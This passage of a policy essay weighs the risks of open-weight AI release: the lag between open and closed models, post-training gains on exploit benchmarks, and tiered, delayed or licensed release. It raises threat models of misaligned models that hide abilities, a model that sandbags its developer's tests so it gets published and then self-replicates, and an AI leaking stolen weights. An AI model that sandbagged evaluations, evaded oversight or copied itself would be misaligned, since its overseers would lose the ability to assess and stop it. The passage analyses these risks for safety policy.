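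In late May 2026, an OpenAI team saw signs that agents were getting onto the internet. OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack on 21 July, about eight weeks later. If open models were 93 days behind closed ones and a warning took eight weeks to come out, everyone else would have about five weeks to act before open models caught up. A company can fix its software in that time, but a legislature can hardly pass a law (the AI Kill Switch Act was still in committee after four months), and an international agreement would take much longer.

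Open models' average lag behind the frontier can also hide abilities in which they have caught up. On CyberGym, a test of finding software flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 in Z.ai's own results, against 83.8 for Claude Fable 5 and 83.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026). It was still behind both at turning flaws into attacks. If open models match the frontier in a dangerous ability, nobody gets an early warning.

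Mozilla's figures suggest that the lag on long tasks might close. Closed models could handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open ones could, but the length doubled every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would catch up after

log₂(1.74) ÷ (1/3.9 − 1/5.5) ≈ 11 months

Dborin's failed date is a reason to be wary of such lines, including this one.

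People can make a published model more capable after its release. According to Z.ai's model card, GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and "every gain comes from post-training", meaning further training of an existing model. The score on ExploitBench, which tests the ability to exploit flaws, rose from 24.4 to 54.4. People who had downloaded GLM-5.2 in June therefore had much of what Z.ai used to build its stronger August model, although they lacked Z.ai's methods and training data. A developer that publishes a model because it is safely behind the frontier has to consider what other people could make of it in two years.

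The lag helps least if the leading closed models are misaligned. They might hide dangerous abilities, so their developers would get no warning, and defenders could not trust them to help stop a rogue open model. Open release might then hardly change the total danger, because the most capable misaligned AI would already be inside a company. Open models might even help a little, since people could use an independent model to check a closed model's work. But an open model trained on the closed model's outputs might share some of its faults.

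Misalignment also undermines testing before release. A reader of Greenblatt's post thought open release would most likely lead to extinction through a powerful model that deliberately does badly on its developer's tests so that the developer publishes it, and then spreads by itself. The developer would believe it was following a cautious policy.

If an insider stole an unreleased model and posted it online, the lag between closed and open models could disappear overnight, and the best public model might be stronger than anything the closed companies were selling. A state would probably keep a stolen model to itself, but a disgruntled employee or an AI like Agent-4 might not. A ban on open release would not prevent such a leak. Good open models might make one slightly less likely, because a thief gains less from stealing a model that is only three months ahead of one he can download.

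### Delay, tiers and limited access

Developers can delay releasing a model's weights instead of publishing them immediately or never. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports. Vetted security partners tested the model in the meantime, and the weights appeared on Hugging Face on 28 August.

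Z.ai could still have cancelled the release during those two weeks. Afterwards, it had no more control than if it had published on the first day. A delay therefore helps only if testers find the problem in time and the developer is willing to act on it. Two weeks may be enough to fix some software flaws, but probably not to learn how a model behaves over months of independent work.

A longer delay would keep every open model a set distance behind the best closed models. Brooks objects to this, and noted in 2025 that OpenAI and Meta were already moving towards it. OpenAI published its GPT-OSS model two days before releasing the stronger GPT-5. Such a gap gives defenders time and allows some dangers to show up in closed models first, but it doesn't make the open model easier to stop once it is released.

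Özcan and colleagues propose tiers in which the degree of openness depends on demonstrated safety. A developer would open a model only when there is credible evidence that people can manage its risks. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, whereas Brooks puts it on whoever wants a restriction. The two sides are closer on testing, since Brooks would accept, if necessary, a requirement for outside evaluation before release and a written explanation of the decision. Both proposals call for scrutiny before release, while the developer can still decide to withhold the model.

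Several arrangements could serve as middle tiers, and they differ a good deal in how much control they preserve.

| Arrangement | Effect on the ability to stop the model | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Short delay | Full control until release, none afterwards | Problems may take longer to appear |
| Fixed gap behind closed models | None after release, but more warning | One developer can ignore it |
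| Weights for approved researchers | The developer knows whom to ask to delete them | One leak makes the model public |
| Research access on the developer's servers | Full control | The developer decides who may look |
| Removing dangerous material from training data | None, but the model can do less harm | Others can train it back in |
| Licence conditions for large hosts | Some influence over those hosts | Private copies are unaffected |

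The leak of Meta's LLaMA weights in 2023 shows that weights can leak even when a developer shares them only with approved researchers. Having researchers work on the developer's own servers avoids that problem, and Greenblatt thinks better access of this kind would make open release much less valuable for safety. But this arrangement requires researchers to trust a company they may want to criticise, so an independent body would have to decide who gets access.

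Greenblatt also wants developers of open models to filter virology data out of training, which he guesses might cut the risk of misuse by a factor of two or three. Filtering probably couldn't prevent rogue replication, because a model would copy itself using the ordinary programming skills that its users want, not specialized knowledge of the kind needed to help with a pathogen.

GLM-5.3's licence is an example of the last arrangement in the table. It requires a security review only from organisations with annual revenue above $10 billion that want to offer the model as a service, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026). Even without the review, these are the hosts a government could most easily order to stop.

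All these arrangements are weaker if they bind only some developers. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release openly. The US government considered sanctions and trade bans against Chinese open-weight models in summer 2026 but backed off after objections from Silicon Valley, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. Z.ai's two-week delay was voluntary, and a competitor with a similar model could have published on the first day.
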